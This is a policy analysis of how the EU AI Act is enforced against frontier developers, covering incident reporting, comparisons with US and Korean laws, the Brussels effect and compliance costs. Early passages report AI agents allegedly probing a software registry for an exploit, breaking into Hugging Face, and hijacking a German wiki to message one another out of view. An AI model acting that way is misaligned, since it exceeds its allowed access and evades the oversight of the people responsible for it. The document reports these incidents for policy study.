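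Whether a developer must report an incident also depends on whether it counts as "serious". In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. Outside researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. Soares says the Act required one, but Euractiv is more cautious, because the law does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

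OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about the takeover but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. The Commission could settle the contradiction by publishing the date of any report it received.

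The EU's reporting duty is uncertain, but no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Fortune (2026). However, outside researchers discovered both the wiki posts and the activity at RubyGems, and a fine for reporting late gives a developer little reason to look harder for such problems itself. The Office would also need to check whether a developer's monitoring works, which is more like an audit than reading incident reports.

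### Quiet progress or a law that companies do not yet feel

Defenders of the Commission's approach can point to cooperation from the companies. OpenAI offered access to its models before it had to, and both companies told the Office about their most serious known break-ins. When the companies' documents proved inadequate, the Office moved from informal contact to formal questions, and then to more questions, within four months. It is also discussing planned changes to alignment and control methods with OpenAI and other leading developers, though the public may never hear about it if those talks prevent an accident.

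The Commission also has a political reason for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to make it pay. A badly prepared case against OpenAI could provoke retaliation and then fail in court, which would make the next case harder.

Critics think companies can still treat the law lightly. Axel Voss, a German MEP and an ally of the Commission's president, called enforcement "not on the level" he wanted. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that information requests are necessary but not enough. OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident has had no known legal consequence, either because the Commission thinks no report was due or because it has not acted. After a year of dialogue, the two companies still volunteered documents that the Office found insufficient.

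A recall, the Commission's strongest threat, is also poorly suited to these incidents because it does nothing about a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut the model down and is using another. He suggested that regulators might instead require the developer to restrict internet access until it has fixed the problem. Such an order would address the danger, though a developer might argue that research models are exempt.

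The evidence so far suggests the law has changed what companies tell officials more than how they build or release models. The Commission already has some of the facts that could show otherwise, and it could publish them without revealing trade secrets.

| Fact to establish | If dialogue is working | If companies do not yet feel the law |
|---|---|---|
| When developers reported each incident | Soon after they discovered it | Only after outsiders had revealed it |
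| What happened to launches | A developer delayed or changed a model because of the Office's concerns | Launches went ahead as planned |
| What followed the autumn questions | Full answers, then commitments that the Office can check | Incomplete answers without a penalty |
| How officials treated the RubyGems case | They explained why no report was due, or acted on the breach | They left the question open |

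The second row would be the most informative. OpenAI released Astra in Europe a month after the Commission's powers began. A record of what the Office asked before that launch, and what OpenAI changed as a result, would reveal more about the law than the number of requests the Office has sent. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape enforcement for years, and the sixth month ends on 2 February 2027.

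## Whether other governments have copied the EU, and what the rules cost

What the AI Office asks of OpenAI could matter to people far outside Europe, because OpenAI sells the same models in Brazil and Japan. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of influence the Brussels effect. She argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its standards around the world without international institutions or other governments' cooperation.

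The Brussels effect takes two forms. In the *de facto* effect, companies follow EU rules everywhere because one way of working is cheaper than several. In the *de jure* effect, other governments pass similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already follow the EU rules lobby for them. Bradford (2021) adds in *The European Union in a globalised world* that European rules are precise and available in many languages, so a country with few expert officials can adapt them more easily than it could write its own.

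People outside Europe can benefit from EU rules even if their own governments haven't copied them. If OpenAI tests a model more carefully to comply with those rules, a Brazilian user benefits from the tests, but Brazil's government can't demand the results. It would need its own law for that, and officials able to enforce it.

### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

Bradford thinks a government can regulate the world's companies in this way only under five conditions. The government needs a large consumer market, the institutions to regulate it, and the political will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move to another country, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical to behave differently in different markets. Bradford calls this last condition non-divisibility, and relies on it most to explain why some firms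 follow one standard worldwide and others don't.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the draft AI Act and tentatively forecast that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the law.

| Condition | Forecast in 2022 | Frontier models by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Companies will comply rather than leave | The leading American developers sell in the EU |
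| Capacity to regulate | High | Broad powers, but a safety team of about 38 people |
| Strict rules | Probably stricter than other countries' | Strictest on fines and official access, but not on publication |
| Targets that can't move | True of some products | True of models on sale, but not of models kept in the laboratory |
| Non-divisibility | True of some products | True of training and testing, but not of launch dates or paperwork |

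Siegmann and Anderljung overestimated Europe's capacity to regulate and underestimated how strictly American governments would. They thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU, but California now requires large developers to publish their full safety frameworks, subject to redactions, and Illinois requires annual audits. In 2026, US officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model, and the European Commission has announced no comparable action.

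As an example of non-divisibility, suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and $10 million testing it to the EU's standard. Its American customers use the same model, so it gains nothing by exempting them from the tests. To give them an untested model, it would have to train a second one. Security is similar, since thieves who steal the weights from a server in Texas get the same model that Europeans use.

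A company can vary other things by market quite cheaply. It can launch in the United States first, apply a stricter filter only for European users, or send an incident report only to Brussels. The *de facto* effect should therefore be strongest for testing and security, and weakest for sharing information with other governments.

The clearest sign of the effect so far may be the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for both California and the EU. It covers the manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework. The EU's Code includes manipulation but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not, so OpenAI probably restored the subject because of Europe. The new framework covers models that OpenAI sells worldwide. It is unclear how much extra testing followed.

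Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their forecast for high-risk uses of AI, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. Nobody can check that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for those uses.

### Four sets of rules for frontier models

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, in September 2025 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, includes rules for "high-performance" AI (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

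| | EU | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same as California | 10²⁶, with other criteria |
| **Published framework** | Public summary only when necessary | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Risk management plan, but no duty to publish it |
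| **Incident reporting** | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Developers must monitor and respond to incidents |
| **Outside audit** | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | None, but the framework must cover the use of third parties | Same as California | None |
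| **Whistleblower protection** | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act | Yes, for staff who deal with critical safety risks | None in the Act | None specific to frontier developers |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

What counts as an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In California and New York, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so neither state's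 definition would have covered it unless it involved that kind of deception. The EU's definition includes serious cybersecurity breaches, although lawyers disagree about whether it covers research models.

California's whistleblower protection also has a gap. It covers safety staff who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators. One of the researchers OpenAI fired in October said his dismissal concerned how he communicated with METR, and this part of the law would not clearly protect such communication.

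The penalties differ even more. South Korea's maximum fine equals about half a minute of sales for a developer with $20 billion in annual sales. In the earlier example, racing was worth $3 billion more than caution, which is a thousand times New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation. The American laws therefore depend mainly on publicity and on developers' reluctance to be caught breaking the law.

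The EU could copy one idea from New York. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to register with a new state office and split the office's running costs, so it does not have to compete with other public services for funding. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a separate team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

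### Who borrowed from whom

Two governments can pass similar laws without one copying the other, so the drafters' stated reasons are useful evidence. California's legislators give theirs in the opening findings of SB 53. They credit a group of experts that advised the state, note that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", and don't mention Europe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also traces key elements of the law to the experts' report.

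The EU could have influenced California's SB 53 without being mentioned, since it published its Code two months before Governor Newsom signed the bill. But California declined OpenAI's request to treat companies that signed the Code as compliant. The final law lets only federal rules substitute for its own, and only for reporting incidents.

The resemblance more likely comes from a common source. The leading developers already had safety frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. The Code and SB 53 both turned that voluntary practice into something regulators could check.

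New York borrowed from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers reportedly agreed to change it, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. The replacement text repeats SB 53's definitions and most of its duties almost word for word, along with its finding about industry best practice. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the California law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal one.

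The computing threshold also appears to come from the United States. California, New York and South Korea all use 10²⁶ operations rather than the EU's 10²⁵. President Biden chose 10²⁶ for a reporting requirement in October 2023, and the three governments use it even though President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

South Korea is the best candidate for European influence. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the Korean law as following in the footsteps of the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law on high-risk AI. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* says Korea's rules on labelling AI-generated content largely align with the EU's, though Korea applies them more narrowly. Both comparisons come from outsiders, not the law's drafters, and Korean legislators were working on AI bills before the EU finished its own.

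The Korean law has so far had little effect on frontier models. In January the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the law's criteria. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which is above the law's computing threshold, so either the other criteria excluded such models or officials doubted the estimate. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it investigates or fines anyone, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

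Korean legislators may soon make the AI Basic Act stricter. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the government designate models that threaten national security or public safety, much as the Commission can designate a model with systemic risk. Its sponsors cited new threats from more capable models. Other bills would loosen the rules, for instance by no longer requiring labels for simple photo editing.

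Europe's influence on other countries' laws therefore seems stronger for particular uses of AI than for frontier models. Critics object even to this much influence. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that countries adopt European rules to keep access to the European market, without a democratic say in them or much regard for local conditions. This criticism applies better to the *de facto* effect, in which nobody outside the EU votes on the rules, than to South Korea's law, which the country's own parliament passed and can amend.

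### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to reach an international agreement instead. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to conclude while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, it would rest on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
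2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The middle two closely resemble measures already in the EU's Code, but the announcement doesn't mention the EU, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of copying. The proposal has no thresholds or penalties yet. The institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated law at home.

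A treaty could reach countries that companies' sales in Europe will not influence, and could cover models that are never sold. But Bradford points out that the Brussels effect works because it needs no political agreement, which is hard to reach and enforce. The G20 includes the United States, whose officials used a G20 summit in September to urge other countries to avoid Europe's approach.

The EU and the United States may be closer than that suggests. Henna Virkkunen told Axios that the EU is working on its own plan for testing models before release and is discussing it with the G7. The Trump administration already has a voluntary testing system, so the EU may end up following the United States.

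### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's cost date from 2021 and concern high-risk uses of AI. The Commission calculated that the rules would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, including the cost of proving compliance. A study it had commissioned put the increase as high as 17%. For a system that costs €1 million to develop, these estimates range from €60,000 to €170,000.

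Siegmann and Anderljung explain that the real cost could be lower because the Commission assumed that companies did not yet meet any of the requirements, and because much of the expense is one-off. But the estimates left out some costs, such as the cost of meeting the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

The estimates are easy to misuse. High-risk systems were expected to make up only 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market, so the added cost averaged over all AI would be 0.3% to about 2.6%. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, predicted that the Act would cut AI investment in Europe by almost 20% and cost €31 billion over five years. The researchers who did the commissioned study replied that their 17% estimate applied only to high-risk systems whose developers started from nothing.

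None of these figures covers frontier models, because the Commission's draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. In the earlier example of fixed costs, a developer with $20 billion in sales spent $8 million a year on compliance, or 0.04% of sales. Even if the true cost were twenty times higher, it would be less than 1% of sales.

Delay could cost much more. If Europe accounts for a fifth of that developer's sales, and questions from regulators in Brussels hold up its whole European business for two weeks, the developer loses about $150 million. A company deciding whether to launch in Europe probably worries more about an unpredictable wait than about the price of an evaluation.

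### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several AI products:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms |

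Meta also withheld some models from the EU altogether. In July 2024 it said the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable for it to release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

These delays hurt European users and businesses. However, they all began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the companies or regulators involved mostly cited other laws. They show that European regulation as a whole can delay AI products, but provide little evidence about the effects of Article 55. Meanwhile, OpenAI launched Astra in Europe a month after the Commission gained the power to fine the company.

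The strongest evidence that a European digital law reduced innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

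The fall in new apps matters because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of hits. Using an economic model, Janssen and colleagues estimated that, in the long run, consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps. They did not try to measure how much people gained from better privacy.

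Like the GDPR, the high-risk rules apply to many small companies that may have no lawyer. The systemic-risk duties apply to very few firms, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model will not give up a project over a €10,000 legal bill, as an app developer might. The study is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed, than about the systemic-risk duties, which it now enforces.

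This reply has two weaknesses. First, the EU's threshold doesn't rise automatically, so it covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. Second, there are so few frontier developers that losing even one potential competitor would matter. If the duties discouraged a sixth company from joining five others, no study of app-store size could detect it, because only one firm would be missing.

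### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has already delayed the more burdensome part of the law. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Constantin notes that the amendments did not change the systemic-risk duties.

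Critics can fairly call the delay a failure. Legislators told companies to prepare for a date and then moved it at the last moment, which penalised those that had prepared on time. The technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready, although the Commission had requested them in 2023, and some member states had been late to appoint enforcement authorities. Colorado, which also tried to regulate AI use by use, likewise promised more than it could deliver on time, and in 2025 it postponed its law on high-risk AI before the law had applied to anyone.

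Supporters can point to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts finished the Code of Practice in under a year, and the duties for these models began on schedule. This suggests that Europe's problem was partly the slow process of setting formal standards for hundreds of different uses, rather than binding law itself.

The Omnibus also made the law stricter where legislators saw an urgent harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after sexualised fake images of real people appeared on the platform. By 2 December the amended Act had banned AI systems that generate such images without consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. The EU added the ban within eleven months, so it can legislate faster than the Act's critics fear, though it will probably move much more slowly on risks that experts dispute than it did on a harm that everyone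 could see.

For frontier models, "corrected" seems the better description so far, but it is too early to judge the high-risk rules. If the standards are ready in time and the rules start in December 2027, the delay will look like a sensible fix. A second postponement would suggest that the rules don't work, or that legislators will always give way when companies complain.

Researchers could also measure whether the systemic-risk duties delay European releases. They could compare the delay between American and European launches for models trained with just over 10²⁵ operations and similar models just under that threshold, before and after August 2025. If the delay grew only for models above the threshold, the duties would be the likely cause. If both groups were equally late, the data protection and platform laws would be more likely causes.
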